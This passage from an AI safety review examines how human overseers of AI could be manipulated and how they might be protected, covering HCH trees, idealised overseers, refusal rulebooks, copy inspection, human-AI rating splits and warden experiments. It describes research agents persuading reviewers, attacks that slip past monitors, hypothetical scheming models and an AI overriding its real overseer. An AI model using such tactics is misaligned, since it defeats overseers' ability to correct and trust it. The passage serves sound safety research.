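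The result supports the basic idea but does not yet establish a firm safe limit. The team also ran every hint through a program that detects injections, so length was not the only protection. They measured length in characters, while Christiano's measure is rarity, and a magic phrase could be both short and rare. The limit also applies to each hint separately, so an attacker might try to spread an attack across several of the many hints in a long task.

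A human reviewer would be unlikely to obey a command hidden in a product review, but might well believe a false claim in one. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude false information from the attacks they try to stop. If a fraudulent review persuades the reading agent that a product is excellent, the buying agent still receives a 9 out of 10. Similarly, a safety reviewer who sees only the answers on a form would not read a manipulative essay, but would still approve the report if the essay had led the person filling in the form to answer "yes" to "Is this model safe?"

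## Idealised and simulated overseers

Dividing work into tiny pieces protects overseers but prevents them from using much of the skill that makes them useful. Another approach lets them use their full skill and improves their circumstances instead. An *idealised overseer* is a hypothetical version of a person who has more time, help or information than the real one, or safer surroundings. Developers could train an AI system to predict what this person would say, or perhaps one day run a detailed simulation of them. HCH is an example of an idealised overseer, since it gives one person a vast number of helpers who are all copies of that person. Nobody has built an idealised overseer, so the arguments for and against the idea rest mainly on thought experiments.

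### How a tree of copies could be corrupted

David Udell's 2022 essay compares HCH to a university building. The reviewer would enter its research wing with a single question and be locked in for several hours with a library, a computer and a set of pneumatic tubes. Whenever the reviewer sends a question down a tube, a copy of the reviewer in a copy of the wing works on it for several hours, but the reply comes back at once, in the reviewer's own handwriting. Each copy can send questions to further copies. People in the lobby see the reviewer go in and come straight out with an answer that may have taken many careers' worth of work.

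If the tree has ten levels and each copy above the lowest level asks ten questions, it contains about 1.1 billion copies. Suppose one question in a million would corrupt the reviewer. A real reviewer might never get such a question, but about 1,100 copies in this tree would. Udell calls these *adversarial questions*. He thinks they probably exist, because people have had limited time to think and have encountered only a small range of questions so far.

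A corrupted copy can do damage without converting any other copy. Suppose the copies in the tree are deciding whether an honesty test can detect scheming. Several levels down, one copy becomes convinced that the company must release the new model whatever the consequences. Another copy asks it whether anyone has found a way to fool the test. The corrupted copy knows of two ways but replies that there are none. The other copy trusts this reply because it seems to come from a copy with the same aims and training, and uses it in its own answer. At the top of the tree, the lie may show up only as slightly more confidence in the test.

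Of the three sources of adversarial questions Udell discusses, ideological arguments are the most familiar. Political manifestos have persuaded some people to abandon their goals and devote their lives to new ones. Udell considers the danger manageable if the company chooses a level-headed person, has them work in a serious frame of mind and warns them about arguments that could change their values. The warning may help less than he hopes, since a similar one made no detectable difference in the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, though those conversations were mostly about facts rather than values.

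Credible threats worry Udell more. In his example, a copy uses a theorem-proving program to look for unforeseen consequences of its work. The program returns a valid proof that, unless the copy acts in a certain way, someone will simulate many instances of the copy up to this moment and then torture them forever. An intelligent and careful person might search for a mistake, find none and give in. Udell accepts that nobody has met a convincing argument like this, but thinks one may well exist somewhere among all possible questions. The possibility that one exists is weak evidence that a tree would find it. Others have little reason to threaten someone with a firm habit of ignoring threats, so this habit may be worth looking for when choosing the person.

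Computer searches could find attacks that no person would think of. A simulated copy of an overseer might have a computer search every possible string of characters for the one that scores highest on some measure. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 280 lowercase letters and spaces. Nearly all are nonsense, but Udell expects that some could change a person's goals, because the brain did not evolve to be secure. People have written few such texts in all of history, which suggests that they rarely come up with them, but there is no similar evidence about unconstrained computer searches.

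Wei Dai pointed out that a hostile AI could also search from outside the tree for a message that seems harmless but leads a copy inside the tree to write an adversarial question itself. Udell replied that he had assumed AI-assisted attackers did not yet have access to the tree. A reviewer of AI-written research can't rely on that assumption, because training agents on the reviewer's approval is itself a search for whatever persuades the reviewer.

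A copy could also abandon its task while keeping all its values. A commenter on Udell's essay imagined a case where someone asks HCH for the capital of France, and the person being copied knows that answering "42" will save the world and any other answer will doom it. A decent person would answer "42". The example is deliberately contrived, but it shows why choosing an honest person may not be enough. Someone who would never mislead their employer in ordinary life might do so if they had the resources of a billion copies and believed the company was about to make a terrible mistake, and this would count as corruption even if they were right.

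Udell had hoped for a more obedient research assistant that works on whatever question it receives. The commenter replied that the argument for trusting HCH is that it imitates a trustworthy person. If developers want it to stay on task when that person would not, they need a different argument, and the commenter had not yet seen a convincing one.

### Patterns that need no attacker

Another commenter thought Udell's comparison with adversarial examples was somewhat misleading. Adversarial examples are almost impossible to eliminate, but they seldom turn up unless something powerful is searching for them. This commenter was more concerned about *attractors*, which they had defined in an earlier essay as sets of messages such that anyone who receives one message will write another from the same set. For example, if reading very sad text makes people write very sad text, a tree of copies could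 fill up with it.

Attractors last because, when a message departs slightly from the pattern, ordinary human reactions bring the next one closer to it again. A display of flashing lights that brainwashes viewers into passing it on would make a terrible attractor, because a small copying error could ruin it. The commenter expected the strongest attractors to look like ordinary human nature, exaggerated. They might include a way of framing a problem, an argument that everyone should be working on something else, a mood, or a conspiracy theory too exciting to keep quiet about. Udell said this had changed his mind significantly, since he had been imagining something like the flashing lights.

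Suppose the reviewer tends to assume that a scheming model will reveal its plans in its written reasoning. They ask their copies to examine the reasoning, and the copies reply with careful findings, which makes the assumption seem even more natural. Each answer may be accurate and every copy may be trying to help, but nobody asks whether a model could scheme without writing its plans down. If each copy has a 90% chance of passing the assumption on, it will last through ten steps about 35% of the time. With a 99% chance, it will last about 90% of the time.

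Human organisations have some protection against this because their members think differently. The members of an HCH tree are all copies of one person, so an assumption that appeals to one will probably appeal to the rest. The copies also communicate through messages that hold far less than a person's memory, so a doubt that seemed too minor to write down is lost.

Some evidence supports the general idea. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people retell an unfamiliar story in a chain, and reported in *Remembering* (1932) that it became shorter and more like stories they already knew. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* catalogues patterns that language models fall into, which is relevant because developers would have to approximate HCH with models that imitate people. Neither source tested a tree of careful researchers, who might notice a pattern and correct it.

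Attractors may be easier to deal with than attacks, because a change to the system can remove them. For example, a company could replace a single person with a team of people who have different assumptions. Some attractors may also be beneficial, since well-reasoned answers could encourage more well-reasoned answers. But the commenter saw no reason to expect a single pattern of good reasoning to take hold regardless of the original question.

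In 2019, Christiano considered a more dangerous possibility, that selection among ideas in a very large tree might favour a pattern of messages that in effect pursues its own goal. The ideas that copies are most likely to pass on will spread at the expense of others, and with 10¹⁰⁰ copies this selection could be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans. The pattern would run on the copies as a program runs on a computer chip, so no copy would need to share its goal or even know about it.

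Christiano hoped to prevent this by making the tree *universal*, which roughly means that we would trust its beliefs over those of any computation it has to deal with, including computations inside the tree. A harmful pattern that exploits a weakness must in some sense contain the knowledge of how to do so. A universal tree would have this knowledge too, and its copies could use it to check one another's work. Udell also credits Christiano with the view that deliberate safeguards will make better use of extra computing power than ideas that do harm by accident. If so, safeguards should keep their advantage as the tree grows. This argument is much weaker if an outside AI is searching for attacks, because the harm would then be deliberate too.

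Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the proposal, did not fully understand it and wanted a concrete example of a harmful pattern made up of secure copies. He also noted a gap in the definition of universality, which depends on what we would trust. A tree that persuades us with invalid arguments could therefore qualify as universal. He believed Christiano intended to close this gap with other protections, such as limits on what each copy sees.

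### A person in protected surroundings

Dai has described an idealised overseer whose main advantage is safety, whereas HCH mainly gives a person more time and help. Dai's overseer would be a *whole-brain emulation*, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce how a particular person thinks. The emulated person would live with other people in a familiar and supportive virtual environment. There, the emulated person would not face the strange situations in which Dai expects human values to fail, and powerful agents in the physical world could not manipulate them.

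Dai suggested giving an AI the ultimate goal of doing what a group of such people would want after careful thought. Running the emulations would take too much computing power, so the developers would also give the AI a hint that, for now, it can serve this goal by learning from real people. If AI-written essays later persuaded the real reviewer that deception by AI no longer matters, the AI might be capable enough to work out that the protected reviewer would disagree. It could then stop learning from the real reviewer.

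An AI that defers to its model of a reviewer protected from bad influence, instead of to the real reviewer, might preserve good values that real people had lost, but it would also be harder to correct. Its model might be poor, and it could dismiss the real reviewer's objections as a sign of corruption when the reviewer may have changed their mind because they learned something. To tell learning from corruption, the AI would need an understanding of good and bad influence that the developers lack.

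Shah raised a different objection. In many cases, he would trust people who are in a situation over idealised people who reason about it from somewhere safe and familiar. A simulated reviewer who has only read about a hospital may not understand what it is like to depend on an AI system in an emergency. On this view, protecting the reviewer also removes some of the experience that would make them a good judge.

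Christiano replied that an idealised person doesn't have to stay somewhere familiar. They can choose the experiences they think will best help them reach correct views, whereas real people have the experiences that circumstances and technology allow. Shah then said he had mistakenly thought the purpose of idealisation was to avoid experiences that might corrupt a person's values, and now saw that it was "having experiences only when ready for them".

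Shah's restatement is a good description of what protection for overseers should achieve, but someone must decide when the person is ready for a new experience. The person may be a poor judge of this beforehand, because they don't know what the experience will do to them. Afterwards, they may approve of having had it only because it changed their standards. If an AI decides for them, it controls much of what they will come to believe. In a simulation, one copy of the person could have the experience and report back before the others decide, though its report might mislead them.

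Christiano accepted that idealisation can distort a person's judgement in other ways. Vladimir Slepnev pointed out that an idealised person might conclude that they are probably in a simulation and change their answers to influence whoever is running it. For example, a simulated reviewer has a reason to delay their verdict if they suspect that the company will shut down the simulation when it receives one. The company could tell the reviewer the truth at the start, but that would include telling them that they are in a simulation and that a powerful AI may act on their answers.

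Self-interest is a related problem. Dai noted that if people's considered values include some selfishness, an idealised person may favour themselves over the real person they are supposed to represent. Shah gave the example of an idealised person who refuses to be waterboarded, even though the experience is important for deciding what to do for the real person. A company could ask someone else to undergo it, but would then have to rely on their description.

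### Why the order of experiences matters

Philosophers had already met similar problems in *full-information theories*, which hold that what is good for you is roughly what a fully informed version of you would want for you. This version acts as an adviser who knows what each of the lives open to you would be like. Peter Railton is a well-known defender of this view. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), examined how an adviser could gain this knowledge.

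Descriptions may not be enough, since reading about a life is different from living it. Sobel therefore considered two ways for the adviser to have the experiences. In the *serial* version, the adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all, but the earlier lives affect the later ones. For example, an Amish person may live without knowing what other options society offers, and an adviser who remembers living in a modern city can't discover what it is like to live without that knowledge.

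In the *amnesia* version, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This lets the adviser experience each life afresh, but the adviser must still compare lives with conflicting values, and there may be no single point of view from which to do that fairly. Sobel also suggested that a perfectly informed adviser might see your ordinary life much as you would see life after severe brain damage, and might even conclude that you would be better off dead.

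Connie Rosati questioned the fully informed adviser's authority in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To appreciate some lives from the inside, a person must have the character and concerns that go with them. Becoming fully informed may therefore make the adviser very different from you, and it is not obvious why you should follow their advice.

Each experience can also change how a person responds to the next. If the simulated reviewer reads about accidents involving deceptive models, then reads philosophical essays on whether AI systems have moral status, they may see deleting a test model as a sensible precaution. If they read the essays first, they may see the deletion as a wrong that the accidents don't excuse. Giving someone "all the information" therefore doesn't determine what they will conclude, because the order can matter, and even ten experiences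 can come in 3,628,800 orders.

With enough computing power, developers could simulate the reviewer many times, vary the order in which each version sees new inputs, and accept only the conclusions that nearly every version reached. This would remove conclusions that depend on the order, but not errors that every version shares. It might also leave developers without answers to the moral questions for which they most wanted an idealised overseer.

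The philosophical objections apply less strongly to factual questions. The reviewer doesn't need to know what it is like to live every possible life to check whether an honesty test works. The order in which the reviewer sees information can still affect a factual judgement, but new evidence can often correct it.

### Copies that start afresh

HCH resembles Sobel's amnesia version, except that nobody recovers the memories. Each copy starts as the same rested person, works for a limited time, sends a reply and ceases to exist. The time limit is at most a day in high-bandwidth oversight and about two weeks in the essay on attractors.

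Starting afresh should prevent the fatigue, complacency and loss of skill that can develop over months of real work. No copy would live long enough for slow persuasion to affect it. But the tree as a whole could still drift, because each copy's reply may shape what the next copy thinks about. An argument could build up through the messages even though no copy remembers it.

Short lives also limit what a copy can understand. In a discussion of HCH, someone asked what ten levels of copies could achieve if each had one day and could ask ten questions. One commenter guessed that they could start without calculus and reach general relativity, but admitted that most people were less optimistic. Together the copies would do about 3 million years of work, but the questioner objected that nobody becomes fluent in calculus in a day. The copies would have to make progress on a subject that none of them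 had time to master.

The essay on attractors expresses particular doubt about philosophy. People seldom make much philosophical progress in two weeks, and if the person starts in an unproductive frame of mind, so does every copy. The person might try to escape it by asking the tree for arguments that could change their mind, but the author expected the tree to return mostly attractors, because arguments that spread easily are not always the best.

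A researcher replied that a reliable enough imitation of human researchers should be able to find any solution they could plausibly find themselves. If attractors would ruin the imitation's work, they might ruin the real work too. The essayist agreed in part, but pointed out that real people differ from one another and remember far more from day to day than a copy can put in a message. The researcher suggested simulating a whole community, giving its members more than two weeks and having them leave notes for the next round. These changes would make HCH more like an ordinary research group, but they would also bring back some long exposure, giving people more time to tire or drift.

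### Goals defined by an idealised person

An idealised person can also define an AI's goal directly. In *indirect normativity*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, developers describe a process for working out what is good, rather than trying to write down the answer themselves, and have the AI pursue whatever the process would conclude. *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, in which the value of a possible world is how good a person would judge it to be after idealised reflection. The result may depend heavily on what the person encounters while reflecting, and the main proposals control this in different ways.

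Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify such a goal precisely. The goal is defined using a mathematical model of a person in a virtual environment with practically unlimited time and computing power. The person eventually produces a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a number, and the AI tries to maximise that number. Christiano did not consider this an adequate way to control AI, but he believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

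In this arrangement, the person largely controls what they are exposed to. They can spend years preparing before they look at anything dangerous. But they also have a computer that can run the kind of unconstrained search that Udell warns about, and they may not know which searches are safe.

The AI is outside the person's virtual world but might still influence them. The person may want to simulate the real world to learn about it, and that simulation would include the AI, which could behave in ways that encourage the person to write a utility function that is easy to satisfy. In a later discussion, a critic called this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. The reply was that the AI can't control a process that ignores it. Ignoring the AI does protect the person, but a person who ignores everything it has influenced may also miss important facts about the world.

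When Christiano published the proposal, a reader raised another problem, that an AI able to gain power may still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition of its goal. Christiano later acknowledged this. He was also concerned, to a lesser degree, that the definition relies on the decisions of hypothetical people very unlike real people.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report that Christiano co-wrote, considers overseers who are closer to real people. It is mainly about how to train an AI to report what it knows, for example that a plan's results look good only because someone has tampered with the cameras. Even if developers solved this problem, people could not simply ask the AI how good the distant future would be under each plan, because the answer may depend on facts the AI cannot yet explain to them and on concepts they don't have.

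In the report's discussion of indirect normativity, people therefore judge only what they can understand. The reviewer considers what would happen to them over the next 24 hours and chooses whom they would trust to make the next judgement, usually tomorrow's version of themselves but possibly someone wiser. That person then chooses a successor, and after many steps the chain may reach someone who can judge the distant future. If the AI reports that a plan would lead to tomorrow's reviewer being manipulated, today's reviewer can refuse to hand over to them.

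This gives a person repeated chances to control their exposure, but it also requires many good decisions. Daily handovers would add up to about 3,650 over ten years. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be about 97%. A later version of the person might correct the mistake, unless it had changed the standards they use to choose successors. A series of changes that each seem acceptable could also end with someone the original reviewer would never have trusted.

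Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) extends the idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In a simple example from the paper, a man who wants a diamond asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this can infer that he would want box B. Inferring what someone would want is much harder when the new knowledge would also change their values.

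Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate people's wishes as they would want them extrapolated, and to act where the results agree. He does not specify which experiences people should have or in what order. This avoids imposing the developers' views about which experiences are safe. However, the AI needs some initial idea of how people want their wishes extrapolated before it can find out, and a mistake at that point could affect everything that follows.

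Yudkowsky also considered a *Last Judge*, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. The judge would be a final check on the whole process and would not have to design anything. But they might have to judge a very strange future after only a brief look, which is difficult for the same reasons that made an idealised person seem necessary.

### Separating deliberation from competition

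Protected surroundings may also help real people. In 2021, Christiano proposed separating deliberation, in which people work out what they want, from competition for money, power and influence. Competition pushes people to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first and to adopt the ideas that spread best. A company that lets its reviewer think for another month may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so both may release their models before either reviewer is ready.

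They could agree to stop competing until the reviewers have finished. Christiano thought such a pause would be very hard to arrange across a whole society, because it would have to halt any economic development that could give someone an advantage later. His alternative is to let trustworthy AI systems protect people and compete on their behalf. People could then take their time, and once they knew what they wanted, they would tell their AI systems how to use the resources gained.

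Christiano expected most people in this future to live in fairly familiar ways, remain isolated from things they could not understand, and change themselves slowly and carefully. He thought they might eventually move into a simulation, but only many years after it became possible and when everyone was ready. As with Dai's emulated person, their surroundings would protect their judgement until they chose to face something new.

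The proposal depends on AI systems that are already trustworthy, so it can't protect the overseers who help to create those systems. A company could still apply the idea on a small scale, for example by making sure that the reviewer's pay and promotion don't depend on whether the company releases the model.

Christiano admitted that persuasion doesn't fit neatly into either category. People need to talk to each other to deliberate well, but talking also lets them manipulate one another. The timing of negotiations is also a problem. Two groups might agree to treat each other fairly while neither knows which will become more powerful. If they deliberate slowly while their AI systems compete quickly, they may know the winner before they reach an agreement, and the winner will have less reason to compromise.

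Dai's main criticism was that people may deliberate as well as they do because of competition. He argued that good habits of reasoning spread partly because societies that adopted them conquered others or became richer. People also use their opinions to show intelligence or loyalty and to win allies. If AI systems take over the competition, it is unclear what will motivate people to think carefully. Standards of reasoning might then drift like fashions in clothing, with nothing to correct them.

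Christiano agreed that competition is an important check and that removing it is frightening. He suggested keeping safer forms of it, such as countries competing to be good places to live. But he saw little evidence that societies would get permanently worse at reasoning. Dai replied that nobody can observe the distant future, and described intelligent acquaintances who had come to believe political conspiracy theories and could not be talked out of them. These cases show that people can reason badly for a while, but not that they would never recover.

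Dai thought that failures of deliberation would probably reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed that failures the wisest people alive today could avoid would reduce it by about 10%, and harder ones by another 10%. He was especially worried that people would use AI to make binding commitments to a mistaken view, and favoured restricting some of these commitments. Even on his lower estimate, he considered bad deliberation about as important a problem as AI alignment, and thought it received 10 to 100 times less investment.

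Christiano had imagined people deliberating for at least ten years, perhaps a generation. Another commenter suggested that competitors might rush to colonise space before biological humans finished deliberating. Christiano conceded that ten years or more might not be realistic. His best guess, which he did not consider very likely, was that societies in the AI era would quickly reach agreements that let some people take years or decades to decide without falling far behind.

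## Screening inputs before they reach the overseer

A real reviewer has to work through whatever the research agents send, unless someone or something else checks it first. Unlike an idealised overseer, they can't put off a dangerous experience until they are ready for it. *Screening* means checking an input and then blocking it, attaching a warning or giving it to a different judge. A company could screen with written rules, copies of the overseer that inspect one another, AI assistants that warn the reader, or a system that divides cases between people and AI raters. Researchers have tested warnings and the division of cases on people, but only arguments support the use of rules and inspection by copies.

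### Rulebooks and refusals

In a 2022 essay, David Udell proposes that the person whom HCH copies should follow a rulebook. This person would never run the unconstrained computer searches that worry Udell, and might reply "unable to safely answer this question" to political questions and to some questions in decision theory, the study of rational choice, which includes how to respond to threats. Udell expects a model that learns from this person's behaviour to follow the same rules.

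After n rounds of amplification without a rulebook, the model learns a function fₙ from the set of possible questions, Q, to the set of possible answers, A. With a rulebook, it learns f′ₙ from Q to A*, which contains every answer in A plus a refusal. The model then refuses many questions it would otherwise have attempted, so it is less capable, but Udell argues that it keeps to the overseer's aims more reliably. He thinks developers can rule out whole subjects and accept the lost capability, so they don't need to foresee every dangerous question.

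A commenter doubted that a model would learn the intended rules. If the training examples never include a strong reason to break a rule, they do not show what the model should do when there is one, so some models would keep to the rule and others would not. Udell agreed that a model would find it hard to infer the right behaviour in such cases. The commenter also pointed out that restricting a person's answers does not change their motives. Someone who believes that only a forbidden answer can save the world will look for a permitted way to convey it.

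Rules can also make a system safe by making it useless. In another discussion of amplification, a researcher argued that a tree of copies would probably keep to human aims if the copies were told not to run arbitrary programs. A critic replied that developers could get the same safety by letting the tree do only simple arithmetic. A claim that a set of rules is safe therefore means little unless it also specifies what overseers can still do under those rules.

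Wei Dai thought Udell's rules would exclude too much. Dai said moral and social progress seem inescapably political, and asked whether people would have to give up hope of this progress keeping pace with technology. Udell replied that people reason hopelessly badly about politics. He wanted the first system to stick to research that people do well and to help design a second system, which could help with politics later.

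Dai also asked about decision-theoretic problems that come from outside, such as a threat from a rival or an offer from a possible partner. Refusing to think about a threat doesn't remove it. These problems worried Udell more, partly because developers may need decision theory to finish making AI safe. He hoped developers could avoid the most dangerous parts of decision theory, as careful researchers seem to have done so far, but he called his own answer inadequate.

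Dai's objections apply more strongly to a safety reviewer than to a research assistant that can choose its projects. Whether a company may expose the public to a given risk is partly a political question, and the company must either release the model or hold it back. If the reviewer declines to judge, someone else decides or a default applies. Holding the model back by default would make it safer for the reviewer to decline, but it would also give the company a reason to weaken the rulebook.

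An agent might learn to exploit refusals. Suppose an agent writes a report containing evidence that the new model is scheming, and adds a long political argument to it. A rule against political material would then keep the evidence from the reviewer. The company could remove the argument and pass on the rest, but only if the two can be separated.

### Copies that inspect other copies

Udell describes another safeguard, which he credits to Christiano and calls *thought policing*. For each copy of the overseer, a second copy reads the record of the first copy's research and looks for signs of corruption. The system then discards the work of any copy that seems to have abandoned its task. This roughly doubles the computation required.

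The tree of 1.1 billion copies in the previous section contained about 1,100 corrupted ones. If inspectors catch 90% of these, about 110 remain. If the inspectors also wrongly flag 1% of honest copies, they discard the work of 11 million, and only about one flagged copy in 11,000 is corrupted. These false flags may be acceptable if a fresh copy can redo the work. They are a more serious problem if inspectors tend to flag everything on a certain subject, because they will flag the replacement too.

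The 90% figure is an assumption and may be far too high for the most dangerous inputs, since an essay that converts one copy may also convert the inspector. However, the inspector knows to look for manipulation. It could also examine the record in small pieces, though working that way brings back the loss of skill that comes with low-bandwidth oversight.

William Saunders suggested that AI assistants could debate whether a question is too manipulative for a copy to see, with a human judge deciding. The commenter on Udell's essay objected that this would bring back the original problem, because an assistant wins by convincing the judge by whatever means work. In the other discussion of amplification, a researcher proposed limiting debaters to sentences that people had written in advance or direct quotations from human texts. A sceptical judge could also reject anything they did not understand.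 These limits would block many unfamiliar attacks, but also sound arguments that nobody had made before.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe two ways of combining human and AI judgement. In *rater assistance*, a person gets an AI helper that points out flaws or does part of the task. In *hybridisation*, people and AI systems rate items separately, and the company uses whichever rating is more likely to be right for each item. If the company chooses between human and AI ratings before people see the items, hybridisation also limits exposure, because people see only the items the company sends them.

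*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested both methods on checking whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict, repeating the whole process 50 times per sentence. The researchers used the most common verdict, and took the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

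The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, getting 71.3% right compared with the AI's 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

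Under this arrangement, people would need to see only 15% of the sentences. But going by the figures, the AI rater made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on sentences it was confident about, which no person would check. This is a serious weakness if someone is searching for attacks, because an output that makes the AI rater confidently wrong will never reach the human reviewer.

The researchers also varied what human raters saw when they judged the uncertain sentences. Individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its verdict. This evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's verdict was correct, and did no detectable harm where the verdict was wrong.

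Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, reaching up to 86%. But when it was wrong, they did worse than raters without help. Another group, who saw one AI argument for each side, were not misled when the AI was wrong but did not benefit when it was right. They may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as any other group's. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

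The combined system reached 91.3% when the human raters saw evidence and decided by majority vote. Practice may explain part of this gain, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. By a later round, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A company would therefore need to retest any aid as its reviewers gain experience.

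Shi and colleagues had less success on their eight safety-related datasets. One kind of help showed raters three possible answers with reasons. The other divided a question into parts, but the AI had often already filled in most of the answers. On questions that the AI got wrong when working alone, committees of unassisted people answered correctly about 36–37% of the time, compared with 21–22% for assisted committees. Unassisted people recognised detailed unsafe plans with 89.7% accuracy, compared with 81.2% under one kind of help and 84.9% under the other. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the help from other differences between the groups, but it fits the earlier finding that AI verdicts and reasoning can lead people to repeat the AI's mistakes.

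Choosing between human and AI answers did not help much either. Across 260 combinations of data and methods, the best rule averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. One reason is that the AI's confidence was a weak guide to whether its answer was correct, though it had tracked accuracy fairly well in the fact-checking experiment. For the two main models, a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one only 73% and 68% of the time (chance would be 50%).

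Value questions are harder still, because there may be no known correct answers to show whose judgement is more reliable. Bridgers and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because people are the source of information about human values. A commenter replied that a capable AI could predict, within its own decision-making, what a committee of people would say and use the prediction as its feedback. The commenter argued that this would be safer because real people are exposed to manipulation. Bridgers and colleagues answered that someone would still have to check the predictions, that values change, and that an AI might behave differently once the checks were over. These checks would expose people to the AI's output again, though perhaps less often.

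### Wardens that warn the reader

An assistant can also watch for manipulation while a person talks to an AI. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with three roles. The *adversary* was an AI with a hidden goal, the *target* was a person or another AI that had to make a decision, and the *warden* was a separate AI that read the conversation but not the adversary's private reasoning.

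After each message from the adversary, the warden either stayed silent or sent the target a short private note that explained its concern and recommended an action. The warden could not block or rewrite the message, and the target could ignore its advice. For comparison, a benign AI with no hidden goal replaced the adversary in some conversations and helped with the same decision.

In the human experiment, 120 participants each made four decisions: which candidate to hire, which files to let a coding agent use, which business plan to present and which fund to invest in. The AI was adversarial in two of the four conversations, chosen at random, and some participants had a warden throughout. In the investment task, for example, the adversary played a broker and pushed a poor fund with a high fee. The adversary ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden ran on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

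The adversary got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden reduced this rate by 45 percentage points for investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business plan. The 19-point reduction for hiring could be due to chance. Giving the adversary a profile of the person's personality and knowledge made no reliable difference, though the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

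The warden also interfered with honest advice. With a benign AI, the share of people who made the right decision fell by an average of 8.6 percentage points with a warden present. In the hiring task, the warden often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the person. In the investment task, it flagged honest advice to seek the highest expected return as possibly manipulative. The false alarms about file access did less harm, because people usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading a single file.

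Whether such a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If a share p of conversations is adversarial, the warden prevents about 35p bad decisions in every 100 conversations and spoils about 8.6(1 − p) good ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more harm than good when p is below about 20%. If a successful manipulation does 100 times as much harm as a spoiled decision, the warden is worth having even when one conversation in 400 is adversarial. That ratio could easily be right for decisions about releasing a dangerous model, but it might not be for hiring decisions.

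The researchers compared different wardens in 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with AI models also playing the target. In one scenario, a lead researcher presses a safety reviewer to release a model despite three unresolved safety findings. In the main comparison, a warden reduced the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but it also reduced the benign AI's success rate by 14.8 percentage points. A warden would therefore break even only if about 40% of conversations were adversarial, again treating both mistakes as equally bad.

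The simulations also tested wardens weaker than the persuader. The strongest model in each of seven model families played the adversary, and the weakest played the target.

| Warden | Adversary's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Same model as the target | 13.5% |
| Intermediate model | 12.8% |
| Same model as the adversary | 10.8% |

Even a warden no more capable than the target provided most of the protection. This may be because noticing pressure is easier for a model when that is its only task. Telling the target to be sceptical, without using a warden, also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

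In the simulations, the adversary succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain the danger in its notes than when it could send only a fixed warning. This may help explain why a general warning did so little in the experiments on conspiracy beliefs. However, the AI targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, and Wachowiak and colleagues do not know whether people responded to the advice itself or simply to being alerted.

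The success of weak wardens is encouraging, but these adversaries were probably easier to catch than a research agent would be. In the researchers' examples, the adversaries used guilt, fear and repeated pressure, which a warden can recognise without knowing much about the subject. The adversaries' standard instructions limited each message to two to four sentences, so the experiments did not test wardens against the long, fact-filled messages that made AI so persuasive elsewhere. The instructions also did not mention a warden, so the adversaries had no reason to hide their tactics from one. If a company trained research agents to win the approval of a reviewer who used a warden, training would favour whatever persuaded the reviewer without alerting the warden.

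### Can a filter recognise manipulation?

Christiano and Dai discussed a harder case, in which an attacker is as capable as the filter and tries to avoid it. Christiano had described a future in which automated systems read most messages first and tell the recipient what effect each is meant to have. Dai imagined someone who tells their AI to convert Christiano to an ideology through a long series of friendly conversations, while avoiding his filters. The filters would have to distinguish these conversations from an ordinary discussion of morality, and it is unclear how they could.

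Christiano proposed that the filter predict how a message will affect the reader, rather than guess whether the sender is malicious. If the message is likely to cause a false belief, the filter can explain the mistake. If it contains a threat, the filter can help the reader follow the policy they have already chosen for responding to threats. He thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. When an attacker writes many messages and sends the one it expects to work best, an equally capable defender can also predict that message's effect.

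He supported this with a simple model. In the reviewer's case, it involves three versions of a judgement, such as a score for how safe a new model is:

- X is the score the reviewer would give after ideal deliberation.
- X′ is the score the reviewer actually gives.
- X″ is the AI's best estimate of X after it has seen X′.

An attacker sends the reviewer a message M to distort X′, in the hope that X″ will move in the same direction. Let K stand for everything the attacker knows, and suppose that the AI knows it too and reasons about it equally well. Before the message, the AI's estimate is E[X | K], the average value of X given K. Afterwards it is X″ = E[X | K, M, X′]. The attacker does not know exactly what the reviewer will say, so it can only predict the average of X″ over the scores the reviewer might give:

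E[X″ | K, M] = E[X | K, M] = E[X | K]

The first step holds because, if the AI could expect new evidence to raise its estimate on average, it should have raised the estimate already. The second step holds because the attacker chose M using only K, which the AI also knows, so the choice reveals nothing new about X. The attacker should therefore expect the AI's estimate to stay the same on average, whatever message it sends.

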